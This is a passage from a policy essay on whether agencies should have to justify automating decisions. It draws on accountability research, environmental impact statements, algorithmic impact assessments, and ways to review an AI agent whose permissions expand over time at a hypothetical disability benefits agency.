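There is less support for the idea that it helps to ask people about their reasoning instead of their results. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that people who had to account for how they decided put less money into a failing project, while those who had to account for the outcome put in more. Another team later copied the procedure as closely as it could and found no effect, then tried again with more participants and stronger pressure to give an account and still found none. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser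 and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) found no effect of either kind of accountability in two experiments on people's tendency to give losses too much weight.

Writing down reasons sometimes seems to do very little. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. At 20 random points in 250 rounds, people in one group had to explain their estimate well enough for a stranger to reproduce it. The explanations didn't make the estimates more accurate, and the data favoured no difference by more than five to one. A second experiment with a simpler rule gave the same result. Having to explain an estimate only made people less confident in it. That could still help managers who are too sure of a supplier's promises,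 but it is a much smaller benefit than better decisions.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a review of nine laboratory experiments, offers one explanation for the mixed findings. It found no overall difference between holding people to their reasoning and holding them to their results, but asking about reasoning worked better for simple tasks and asking about results worked better for complex ones. This is tentative, because only three of the experiments involved simple tasks and the findings varied widely within each group. But deciding whether to replace forty caseworkers is a complex task, so the agency should probably have to explain beforehand why it expects waiting times to fall and also report later whether they did.

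Results are easy to manipulate, though. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year. The managers adjusted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. A benefits agency with a target for average waits could similarly improve its results by deciding the easy claims first. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that checks on reasoning can become ritual, with staff spending their effort on looking rigorous. They recommend testing any new scheme in careful field trials before relying on it.

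### Fifty years of environmental statements

Agencies may not respond to a duty to justify decisions as laboratory volunteers do, because they have lawyers and budgets and answer to a minister. The longest test of such a duty on whole agencies began in 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in the United States. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits a project that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement that describes the likely harm and compares alternatives. The public can comment on a draft.

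Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency that has studied the environmental effects of its alternatives may still choose the most harmful one. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a permit for a ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court held that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Act requires agencies to record their reasons, but opponents can enforce that duty in court if the record is inadequate.

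Some decisions did change. Around 1990 the Department of Energy was under pressure to choose a technology for making tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. The environmental review kept the choice open while the Cold War ended and the need for tritium shrank. James Watkins, the energy secretary, told Congress in 1992 that he thanked God for the Act, because the pressure might otherwise have forced the wrong technology on the country. The delay seems to have helped at least as much as the analysis. An agency that waits a year to buy an AI agent may also be lucky and get a better one, but its claimants have to keep using the existing system during that year.

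The political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service for *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). The agencies needed environmental specialists to write their environmental impact statements, and these specialists then argued for changes from the inside. Taylor thought this worked because the specialists had allies outside the agencies. An engineer could ignore a biologist's objection to a dam, but that was harder if an environmental group might take the objection to court. In the benefits agency, a tester who finds that the AI agent misreads psychiatric reports may also need outside allies.

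Agencies make many changes to avoid writing a full statement. If an agency alters a project until its effects are no longer significant, it can write a much shorter assessment instead. Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, drew attention to this practice in 2002, when federal agencies were producing roughly 50,000 short assessments a year and only a few hundred full statements. He thought the changes could bring real environmental benefits, but few agencies checked afterwards whether the promised protections had worked. Canada's impact levels create a similar incentive, since a department might keep a caseworker in charge of refusals so that its system is rated at a lower level.

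Environmental impact statements also show how a duty to give reasons can go wrong. In 1997 the White House Council on Environmental Quality reviewed the first 25 years of the National Environmental Policy Act and found that agencies sometimes consulted people only after they had in practice decided. It also found that agencies wrote long documents to protect themselves in court. The council later calculated that full statements completed in the 2010s took four and a half years on average, and that final versions ran to more than 600 pages. The writing did not cause all of this delay, since agencies also wait for money, permits and changes of plan. Still, if reviewing an AI agent took that long, the agent would be obsolete before the review ended.

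In May 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental impact statements harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal regulator had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court wanted more about the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled that the regulator did not have to consider the effects of those separate projects, and that judges should defer substantially to agencies on what a statement covers. It also said that courts should not overturn an approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

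If Taylor was right, the ruling should make it easier for agencies to ignore their own specialists. It should also shorten the documents. Researchers could compare projects from before and after 2025 to see which effect matters more, although Congress and the White House were changing the rules at about the same time.

### Lead in petrol

Since 1981, American agencies have also had to compare the costs and benefits of their major regulations before issuing them. The best-known success is the limit on lead in petrol. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency was considering loosening it. Its economists then estimated that the benefits of a stricter limit, including healthier children and lower car repair bills, would far exceed the cost to refiners. In 1985 the agency cut the lead allowed in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams to 0.1.

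The economist Richard Morgenstern, who had worked at the agency, included this case among twelve in *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997) and concluded that analysis had generally improved the rules. But Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock (an economist, not the psychologist of the same surname) looked at the wider record in a 2008 article and found little evidence that economic analysis had substantially improved regulation. Many of the analyses did not meet basic standards.

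These conclusions are compatible. The analysis of lead clearly favoured one side while officials could still change their decision, and an agency might get a similar result if it tested an AI agent and found that the agent wrongly refused half of all claims. For most proposals, the result is less clear, and officials who already favour one side can usually find assumptions that support it.

Courts seem able to improve the analysis itself. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. It found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. The commission did not reissue the rule, and in 2012 it gave its staff stricter guidance on economic analysis. Jerry Ellig of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets,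 scored the commission's analyses from before and after the ruling and found the later ones better.

Ellig's finding is about documents, so the commission may have written better analyses for rules it would have adopted anyway, or it may have avoided rules that were hard to defend. Avoiding them would change its decisions, but the change could be for the worse if a good rule's benefits were hard to quantify. The benefits agency might likewise be tempted to choose projects whose savings are easy to count, such as cutting caseworkers' jobs, over projects that would help claimants in ways it had never measured.

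### What changed in the AI trials

Public bodies in the Netherlands have tried an assessment that starts with the reasons for using an algorithm. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the interior ministry in 2021. A team first discusses what problem it wants to solve and what legal basis it has. It then considers the data, the software and how people will use the output. Finally, it asks whether the system would infringe anyone's rights and, if so, whether a less harmful method would work.

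Staff from the university later guided 15 public bodies through the assessment and published their lessons in 2024. The clearest benefit was that lawyers, programmers and managers discussed the system together. This could lead a team to drop a bad idea, but the pilots cannot show how often it did, because there was no comparison group. The university's staff had also helped create the method they were assessing.

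A trial with private companies had a more obvious conflict of interest. Open Loop, a programme that Facebook had started and supported, ran it. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes how ten European start-ups tried out a draft law in late 2020, two of them for only the first week. Each company chose one of its own products and put it through a simplified assessment, which nobody enforced. One product estimated the risk of fraud in bank account applications. In the last week, the companies received a guide with a list of steps, examples of harm and possible safeguards.

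Every company said it would change its assessment after reading the guide. Rogervoice, which turns phone calls into text for deaf people, noticed that its software might work less well for people of certain ages or with certain accents. Before reading the guide, most companies had looked mainly for technical faults, and only 40% had considered the consequences of their own safeguards. The published percentages for these steps are all multiples of 20, so they may represent as few as five companies.

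The companies therefore improved their paperwork, and some said they were revising their internal procedures. The trial could not show whether a company would abandon a product, because the draft law did not require companies to justify using one. Andrade and Kontschieder recommended adding an assessment of the system's "legitimacy and necessity". They also advised lawmakers to rely on procedures like the one in the trial rather than fixed lists of high-risk uses. The EU was then deciding how to regulate AI, and Facebook had much to gain from flexible rules.

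Algorithmic impact assessments at a large audio-streaming platform led to changes in its products. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysed 107 assessments and interviewed eight employees. Teams improved search and recommendations, added safeguards against promoting content by accident, and limited the data they used to what they needed. Some suggested having editors choose more of the content, which would return a little of the work to people. But the assessments focused on harms and how to test for them, so a team could complete one without asking whether an algorithm should do the job.

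Teams did not always fix the problems they found. They lacked time and engineers, and this work competed with new features until the company made it a general priority. Some teams had inherited old software they did not fully understand, and others depended on systems that belonged to colleagues with different priorities. The benefits agency could easily run into this last difficulty. Its project team might discover that the AI agent misreads faint scans, but that another department owns the scanners and has no money to replace them.

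European law has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since 2018, but researchers still know little about their effects. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 usable responses to a survey of people who had worked on DPIAs. Nine in ten respondents used a text template, and 72% drew on an internal list when choosing safeguards. Lack of time was among the biggest problems for 59%. Only 17% included a representative of the people whose data the organisation would use.

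These habits make it easier to add a standard safeguard, such as encryption, than to question the project. But the survey covered how people carry out assessments, not whether the results changed or stopped anything. Most respondents rated their results as good or very good, but they were rating their own work. Only 7% said their organisation published its assessments, so outsiders can rarely check them.

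One published assessment changed a product's design and terms, but not the government's decision to use it. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry commissioned an assessment of Microsoft Office, which found that the software was sending Microsoft data about how officials used it, without telling them properly. Microsoft changed the software and its contract with the Dutch government the following year, and the government went on using Office. The government had about 300,000 computers running Microsoft's products, so the company had a strong reason to listen. A small town that found the same fault would have had much less influence.

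A pilot gave useful evidence to San José, California, the city that founded the coalition behind the vendor forms Kuehnert and colleagues studied. From 2023, the city let companies mount cameras on a city vehicle and test software for detecting potholes, dumped rubbish and vehicles people were living in. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that the software was 70–75% accurate at recognising lived-in recreational vehicles, but only 10–15% accurate for lived-in cars. In a later test, it identified potholes correctly 97% of the time. By 2025, the city was extending the pothole cameras from street sweepers to parking enforcement vehicles.

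The pilot gave the city good grounds for using the software to detect potholes, but not parked cars. A single assessment of "object detection" could have hidden this difference. It is less clear that having to write reasons influenced the city, since any sensible buyer would prefer software that works. The accuracy results also did not settle the most contested question. Campaigners feared that the city would use the software to move homeless people on, which a more accurate detector would make easier.

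### Projects that leave no record

If a justification duty works well, much of the evidence for it will be missing. Suppose a manager at the benefits agency reads the questions about alternatives, realises that late medical forms cause most of the delay, and pays doctors to return them sooner. She never proposes an AI agent, so nobody writes an assessment. A researcher who later collected the agency's published assessments would find only the projects that had not been dropped. Counts of assessments filed and of American systems withdrawn at a deadline also leave out decisions like hers.

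Comparing agencies that write good assessments with agencies that write bad ones doesn't show whether the assessments made the difference. An agency that writes a thorough justification probably has capable staff who would have tested the software anyway. If its claimants do better than those of an agency with a careless assessment, the staff may be the reason. The comparison can also make thorough assessments look less useful than they are, because agencies may write their longest ones for their most dangerous systems, which go wrong more often however well people prepare.

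Interviews help explain how a change came about, but officials can't be sure what they would have done without the duty to justify their decisions. Someone who spent three months on an assessment has a reason to believe it mattered. A manager whose project failed the assessment may say he had already lost interest in the project.

A government could get better evidence by introducing the duty in stages. Suppose it has 40 agencies that often propose to automate decisions. It could draw lots to choose ten agencies to start writing justifications, then add ten more every six months until all 40 have the duty. Every agency ends up with the same duty, which makes the lottery easier to defend. In each six-month period, researchers would compare the agencies that already had the duty with those still waiting for it. They would not compare an agency's proposals with its own from two years earlier,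 because AI improves so quickly that the older proposals would be for different technology.

The researchers would need to know about projects that never got as far as an assessment. All 40 agencies, including those still waiting, would send a short notice to a central office whenever someone first asked for money to explore automating a decision. The notice would name the decision and a person to contact. Agencies should not have to give reasons in it, because that would impose a small version of the duty on those still waiting. The researchers would then follow every proposal to see whether the agency launched it, dropped it or changed it, for example by having the software advise caseworkers instead of deciding alone. They would also compare the number of notices from agencies with and without the duty, to see whether it discouraged people from proposing anything.

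A fall in the number of AI systems would not prove that the duty had worked, because officials might have dropped good projects to avoid the paperwork. Independent reviewers should examine samples of both the proposals that agencies dropped and those they launched, without knowing which agencies had the duty. A year after each launch, they should check errors and waiting times. If the duty mostly stopped projects that the reviewers considered promising, the government should simplify or abandon it.

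Agencies might rush to launch their systems before their turn came. The government could limit this by giving each group only a few weeks' notice. It could also test the finding about timing by holding a second lottery among the agencies with the duty, to decide which teams wrote their justification before speaking to any supplier and which wrote it after choosing one. If Tetlock and colleagues' results carry over to government, the teams that wrote it before speaking to suppliers should drop or change more of their projects.

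The main difficulty is finding enough proposals to study. If agencies would normally drop 20% of proposals and the duty raised this to 30%, a simple comparison would need about 290 proposals with the duty and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the duty raised the figure only to 25%, the study would need about 1,100 in each group. Both numbers would probably be higher in practice, because proposals from the same agency tend to have the same outcome. Canada's whole federal register listed only 409 systems, so several governments would probably have to run the study together.

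## Who should judge the justification?

Once the benefits agency has written its justification for letting an AI agent decide disability claims, someone has to judge whether it is good enough. That could be the agency's director, an outside expert, a committee, an elected council, a regulator or a court. These options differ in independence, expertise, speed, cost and authority to refuse approval.

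*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the American research institute Data & Society, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which people must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. An organisation that only audits itself doesn't meet this definition, however careful it is, because the same people explain and judge. Data & Society also wants whoever gathers the evidence to be independent of both the organisation and the forum.

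Menlo Park, California, separated the assessment from the decision in 2016, when a developer wanted to build near the centre of town. City planners hired a consultancy to estimate the effects, and the council made the decision. But an independent assessment can still be too narrow. The consultancy expressed every effect, including those on schools and street safety, as a cost or gain to the city's budget.

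### The agency as its own judge

The agency knows its own work better than any outsider, and it can decide within days at little cost. It also wants the savings.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) explains how a legal duty can lose its force inside an organisation. American law banned employment discrimination without saying clearly what employers had to do, so personnel departments worked that out themselves. They wrote policies, ran training courses and set up complaints procedures, partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits, and other employers copied them. Judges then came to treat these measures as signs that an employer had obeyed the law, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Since 1998, for example, employers have been able to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had a reasonable complaints procedure and that the worker unreasonably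 failed to use it.

Edelman and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such symbolic compliance. Judges were most likely to defer when the person suing had little power, which would describe most disability claimants.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) found the same process in privacy law after interviewing engineers, privacy officers and executives at firms that sell compliance products. Companies interpreted vague laws as a matter of managing their own risk, while clear ones often required only procedures, so software could produce the necessary records. The interviews show how companies turn the law into paperwork, but they cannot measure how much privacy people lose as a result.

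A duty to justify automation could easily turn out the same way, because "adequate reasons" is vague and a form is easy to fill in. The benefits agency might buy a template, fill it with reasons that worked for other agencies and collect three signatures. If a claimant later sued, the judge might see a complete file and conclude the agency had considered the matter properly. The claimant would then be worse off than if the duty had never existed.

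The law professor Andrew Selbst accepts much of this criticism but thinks assessments can still be worth requiring. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) gives them two purposes. The first is to make developers think about harm early enough to prevent it, which Selbst expects to work only in organisations with some sense of social obligation. The second is to record what developers decided, what they tested and why, so that lawmakers can learn how these systems go wrong. Even a firm that only wants to comply leaves some record. Selbst suggests that the industry may come to accept the work as normal and need less enforcement.

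His second purpose still depends on the records being informative. More than half of the vendor forms that Kuehnert and colleagues studied gave no performance results, and a regulator would learn little from a thousand such forms. The argument therefore supports asking factual questions, such as how often caseworkers and the agent each make mistakes, and having a central office collect the answers. Selbst also concedes that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law and could waste it on a weak one. Legislators could deal with Edelman's problem more directly by stating that a completed justification is no defence in court.

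Employees can also act as a check. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection, because trade secrecy hides so much software from outsiders. Edelman worried about organisations shaping the meaning of the law that governs them, but Katyal hoped to use that influence, mainly because governments seemed unwilling to act. Whistleblower protection is the most promising of these ideas for public agencies. In Robodebt, officials had legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began, but the public had no access to it.

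### A reviewer the department picks

Canada requires an outside opinion on systems at impact Level II or above. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks for at least one expert at Levels II and III. Level IV systems need at least two experts, who must write two independent reports. Reviewers can come from other government bodies, universities, campaign groups, trade unions or private firms, and normally need five years' relevant experience. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

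The reviewer first checks the department's answers to the AIA. If the answers don't support the impact level, the review stops until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. This is a useful check on a department that has scored its own risks too low. If the benefits agency had described the harm of a wrongful refusal as "brief", an expert on disability benefits would probably object.

But the department chooses the reviewer, and it can decline the recommendations if it explains why. The guide tells departments to look for conflicts of interest, which may include paying the reviewer, and warns them about reviewing each other's projects. A senior official considers the report and the department's response before launch. The reviewer cannot stop the system, even after finding what the guide calls a major issue.

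The department must publish the review before the system goes into production. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents this, the department can instead publish a plain-language summary that it writes itself in consultation with the reviewer. The guide only encourages departments to publish their response, so readers might learn of a serious fault and never find out whether anyone fixed it.

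Reviewers receive the department's reasons for automating, but judging those reasons is not among the eleven areas the guide lists for them to assess, which range from data quality and security to staff training. A reviewer can still add that the agency could instead pay doctors to return their forms sooner. However, the review can't happen until the system is finished enough to examine, and by then the department will have spent most of the money.

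### The West Midlands committee

A standing committee can build experience that a reviewer hired for one project cannot. Since 2019, a committee of outside specialists has advised police in England's West Midlands on the ethics of their data projects. Its members can support a project, attach conditions, ask for more information or advise against it. They publish their papers and minutes, but the chief constable makes the final decision.

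The committee seems to have asked for more information or set conditions far more often than it has rejected a project. In 2019, for example, it said that too many questions remained unanswered about a tool for predicting which offenders would go on to commit more harmful crimes.

The committee's best-known refusal came in 2020, when it unanimously declined to support a proposal to continue with a Home Office-funded system for predicting who would commit a first violent offence with a knife or gun within two years. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75%, then found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. After they corrected it, accuracy fell below 20%. Journalists learned of the failure from the committee's published papers.

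This is weaker evidence of the committee's independence than it may seem, because the developers found the error themselves and few people would defend a tool that was usually wrong. The case does not show whether the committee would oppose an accurate tool that senior officers badly wanted, or whether the officers would listen if it did.

### What city councils turn down

Elected councils can refuse outright. More than twenty American cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, which require the police and other departments to get approval for technologies such as drones and number-plate readers. Green takes his model for local government from the ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A department there must publish a report on how it would use a technology, the effects of that use and the rules that would govern it. The council discusses the report at a public meeting,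 then votes.

There is no central count of refusals, but councils appear to approve most of what departments propose. In 2016 San Diego's council approved thousands of "smart" streetlights, mainly to save energy. Residents learned in 2019 that the lights had cameras and that the police were using the footage. The outcry led to a surveillance ordinance in 2022 and a privacy board to advise the council. A year later the police asked for 500 streetlights with cameras and number-plate readers, and the council approved them against the board's advice. Seattle's council approved new police cameras in 2024 despite objections from its surveillance advisory group.

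Councils have been firmer about whole categories of technology. San Francisco banned its departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Cambridge did the same in 2020. Green notes that such bans still took determined campaigning. But San Francisco's police were not using the technology at the time, so the ban did not take away a tool they relied on.

A low refusal rate could also mean that the ordinances work, if departments drop proposals they would be embarrassed to defend in public. But the votes in San Diego and Seattle show that councillors can hear serious objections from their own advisers and still approve a system. Councillors answer to voters, few of whom are disability claimants, so a council under pressure to cut spending might be willing to let an agent stop claimants' payments.

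### Comments, challenges and approval

The public can also take part directly. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the AI Now Institute, sets out a procedure for this. Before acquiring a system, an agency would publish its definition of an automated decision system, describe the system it wanted, assess the likely harms and plan how outside researchers could examine the system later. The public would then have time to comment. If the agency still had not fixed a serious fault in its assessment, people could challenge the assessment before an oversight body or a court, which could block the system's use. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with only a short update if little had changed.

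The definition comes first because agencies can otherwise avoid the duty through their choice of words. Reisman and colleagues don't want anyone to have to assess a spell-checker, but they would make every agency publish its definition, even those that believe they have no such systems, so that the public could dispute it. Under that rule, the Small Business Administration, which reported no high-impact AI and had no process for finding any, would have had to show its reasoning.

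For state and federal agencies, Green suggests adapting the procedure for making American regulations. The agency would publish its proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responded to them. He presents this as a form of democratic approval, but the agency would still make the decision, so the process is closer to a consultation that courts can enforce.

Consultations also favour people with time and money. A software company can pay a lawyer to write a fifty-page response, while a claimant in constant pain may not know that the agency has asked for comments. The agency would learn more if it paid claimants' groups to test the agent on the kinds of cases they see.

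### A licence for each use

A licensing authority could combine expertise with the power to refuse. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, it could license a system for one purpose but not another. They cite research finding that people who searched the web extensively for information about Parkinson's disease had tended to show slight tremors in their mouse movements months earlier. An authority could let doctors use such signals for early diagnosis but forbid companies from using them to discriminate. Similarly, it could license an AI agent to approve disability claims but not to stop payments.

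The authority could require audits and regular renewal, as many places do for older drivers, and charge fees to fund its work. But it would need expertise that existing bodies may lack. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge the criticism that the organisations writing standards for the EU's AI Act are poorly equipped to judge civil rights questions, but reply that these organisations may have to adapt until something better exists.

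A national regulator could determine how accurately the agent reads medical evidence, but someone closer to the agency would still have to judge whether the agency needs an agent.

### Courts come last

Courts are the most independent of these judges. American courts generally assess a regulator's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers think of later. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars. The regulator had concluded that the seatbelts would not work well, but had not considered requiring airbags alone. It issued a new rule the following year. By the Court's reasoning, a judge could fault the benefits agency for never considering caseworkers assisted by AI.

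However, a court can rule only after somebody sues, and by then the system is usually running, as it was in the SyRI and *Bridges* cases. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. In 2018 a state court ordered officials to stop using the method because they had not given proper public notice before adopting it. The ruling supports Citron's argument that new software can amount to a new rule, but people had already lived with the cuts for about two years.

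| Judge | Independence | Expertise | Speed and cost | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployer** | None | Knows the work best | Days or weeks; cheap | Yes, but with little reason to use it |
| **Peer reviewer** | Limited, since the department chooses | Good within one field | One to three months; fairly cheap | None |
| **Expert committee** | Good if members don't depend on the deployer | Good, and grows with experience | Weeks or months; fairly cheap | Usually none |
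| **Elected council** | Separate from the department, but not from voters | Usually little | Months; backlogs build up | Yes, though councils seem to use it rarely |
| **Public comment** | High | Uneven | Months; moderate cost | None, unless a court or oversight body enforces it |
| **Licensing authority** | High at first, with a risk of capture | Good on products, weaker on local needs | Months or more; expensive | Yes |
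| **Court** | Highest | Good on law, weaker on technology | Often years; expensive | Yes, usually after harm has begun |

### The price of a strong judge

Anyone who can refuse a system can also delay it. San Diego allowed a year to review the technology its departments already used, but the departments found hundreds of items and the council had to allow three more years.

A government can limit the delay by giving the judge a deadline and by ruling once on minor uses for all agencies, as British ministers do for classes of radiation practice. It must also say what happens if the judge misses the deadline. Automatic approval would be reasonable for an agent that requests missing forms, but an agent that stops payments should stay switched off until someone has decided.

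Strong judges can also be captured, meaning they come under the influence of those they judge. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The licence fees that Malgieri and Pasquale favour could make a regulator depend on the companies it licenses. A department can influence a single reviewer even more easily, since it decides whether to hire that person again. One protection is to let people with opposing interests, such as a union or a claimants' group, see the evidence and appeal against an approval.

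Vendors often object that a review would expose their trade secrets. When Idaho cut disabled people's care budgets, officials at first refused to reveal the formula on these grounds. The claimants' lawyers eventually obtained it, and their experts found that it rested on badly flawed data. Reisman and colleagues reply that a system's existence, its purpose and the agency's own assessment are unlikely to be trade secrets. They want the agency to make vendors waive secrecy over testing and discriminatory effects before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

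American companies may also argue that licensing restricts their freedom of speech, as the facial recognition firm Clearview AI argued about an Illinois privacy law. In 2021 a court there applied a constitutional test less demanding than the strictest one, and Malgieri and Pasquale think courts might treat a carefully drafted licensing scheme the same way. The objection matters less for the benefits agency, because a government can restrict what its own departments buy.

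For a small town, a full review could cost more than the software. Malgieri and Pasquale mention a possible licensing threshold of more than a million people affected, but they oppose a blanket exemption for small firms, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. A deployer's size matters less than how many people its system affects and how badly. Several towns considering the same product could share a committee and its tests, as long as each town gave its own reasons for needing the product.

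Politicians might also reject a good system because it is unpopular, or approve a bad one after a frightening crime. A score for choosing which families to investigate is easy to attack, even if it keeps children out of hospital. The best protection is to require politicians to justify rejecting a system too. A council that turned down the disability agent would have to defend the eight-month wait and the caseworkers' own mistakes, and reconsider if a trial produced better evidence. Some politics would and should remain, because experts have no special authority to decide how many more wrongful refusals are acceptable in order to save money.

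### Making refusal possible

Canada's late peer review and San Diego's streetlights both support judging the reasons before the agency buys anything. But a rule that covered only purchases would miss systems that agencies get for free. Reisman and colleagues describe how Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the arrangement expire after journalists exposed it. The duty to justify should therefore apply to the first serious plan to use a system, however the agency would acquire it.

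An agency has little evidence about a system it has not tried, so there should be two reviews, as in the American policy on autonomous weapons. At the first, the benefits agency would have to show that it had a problem an agent might solve better than the alternatives. At the second, after a limited trial, reviewers would consider whether the agent was good enough.

There is some evidence that personal responsibility works, so requiring a named official to sign the justification may be more than a symbol. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, compared the diversity programmes of 708 American employers over three decades. Training courses did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers that made particular staff or a committee responsible for progress did better. The study was not an experiment and did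 not cover AI, but it suggests that the person who signs should also have to report the results a year later and have the authority to switch the agent off.

Even a judge with little power is more useful when its work is published. The West Midlands committee could not overrule the police, but its published papers let everyone see that the violence predictions had failed. Canada should require departments to publish their responses to peer reviews, so that readers can see whether the reviews had any effect. Where part of a review has to stay secret, the reviewer, not the department, should write the public summary.

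The power to refuse works best alongside milder options, because a judge who can only accept or reject will be reluctant to reject a project with some merit. A committee like the one in the West Midlands could let the disability agent approve claims while caseworkers kept handling refusals. But for decisions as serious as stopping payments, somebody outside the agency should be able to say no. Expert committees have the knowledge to do this but usually not the power, which belongs to councils that seem reluctant to use it. A government could give the committee a veto that elected politicians could override only in public and with written reasons. Under that rule, San Diego's councillors could still have approved the streetlights, but they would have had to answer their privacy board's objections.

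Finally, an approval should expire. Otherwise critics have to persuade somebody to reopen a decision that the agency regards as settled. Texas has set expiry dates for most of its state agencies since 1977, and although the legislature renews most of them, it has abolished or merged dozens. Two years would give the benefits agency time to show whether waits had fallen and whether more people were wrongly going without money. If it could not show this, the approval would lapse and caseworkers would take the claims back. The agency would therefore have to keep enough caseworkers until then to handle the claims.

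## Can one justification cover an AI agent?

A two-year approval is based on the assumption that the agency will still be running roughly what it asked to run. That was a fair assumption for older software. A program that scores claims for fraud does only that unless somebody starts a new project to change it. Officials wrote most justification duties with such software in mind, so a deployer assesses one system and one kind of decision before one launch date, an approach that doesn't fit AI agents well.

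An agent that handles disability claims makes many kinds of decisions. It chooses which doctor to write to, judges whether a form is complete, weighs medical evidence and may stop a payment. Canada's questionnaire would produce one score for all of these. If the agency bases its answers on the agent's most harmful action, even a letter about a missing form may need a deputy head's approval. The power to stop payments would be treated as clerical work if the agency based its answers on the typical action instead.

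The system changes too. Developers release new models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones, so the agency may have to switch. A new model can be better overall and still make mistakes on claims that the old one handled well, and the agency's test results apply only to the old one.

An agent may also pass work to other agents, such as one that a contractor runs to check employment records. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that several agents together can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each one alone. A mistake at one step can also grow at later steps. If the contractor's agent confuses two people with the same name, the disability agent may reason correctly but from the wrong work history.

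The assumption that an agent has a single launch date is the hardest to defend, because an agent's permissions can grow in small steps. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, gave coding agents to its own developers in October 2025 and at first barred the agents from connecting to outside tools. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to other agencies and to allow approved tools. It also let the agents run some commands in a protected space without asking a person each time, to reduce the strain on the people approving the commands. GovTech had planned the expansion and tested its safeguards, but an office that made the same changes piecemeal would have no single date on which it launched a more autonomous agent.

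### From drafting letters to closing claims

Suppose that the benefits agency gets its agent in January to help with correspondence, and that the agent is closing claims by November.

| Month | What changes | How it looks to the agency | What the agency should have to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | The agent drafts letters asking for missing medical forms, and a caseworker sends them | Office software | A sentence explaining why no justification is due |
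| **March** | It sends the letters itself | Fewer clicks | A short justification for all such requests |
| **April** | The vendor replaces the model | An update | New results from the same tests |
| **May** | It summarises medical files for caseworkers | A reading aid | Its first full justification |
| **July** | It recommends approval or refusal | A second opinion | A new justification, with trial results |
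| **August** | It asks a contractor's agent about claimants' work history | A data connection | An amendment covering both agents |
| **September** | Caseworkers, now fewer, approve its recommendations in batches | No change | A justification for full automation |
| **November** | It closes a claim if a form has not arrived within 30 days | Tidying up | A justification for ending claims, and a second look at the one from March |

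The batch approvals are easy to miss because nobody alters the software, and the effect of the closures is easy to misjudge. Suppose the agent asks for forms in 60,000 of the year's 100,000 claims, and 2% of these requests are mistakes because the form has already arrived or the claim doesn't need it. Until November, the 1,200 people affected only had to make a phone call. If one in ten of them fails to sort the matter out within 30 days, the agent will now wrongly close 120 claims a year, and the agency's records will show that the claimants didn't reply.

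The agent's permission to send letters stayed the same, but it became dangerous because the agency added another permission eight months later. Even someone writing a careful justification in March would probably not have foreseen this.

### Rules for systems that change

Under Government of Canada guidance, a department must treat an existing system as new and complete an updated algorithmic impact assessment if a change to the system's scope or functions could affect the decision. Such changes include improving its analytical capabilities, applying it to a different group of clients, or using it for another service. Security patches do not count, nor does retraining that leaves the system's capabilities largely unchanged.

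The directive does not cover drafting documents, so the agency would not need an assessment in January. It would need its first in May, for the summaries, and another in July, for the recommendations. A more capable model would probably count as a modification as well, though the department judges that for itself. The batch approvals would probably not require a new assessment, because the directive's examples of modifications all concern the software or where the department uses it, and only the caseworkers' habits have changed.

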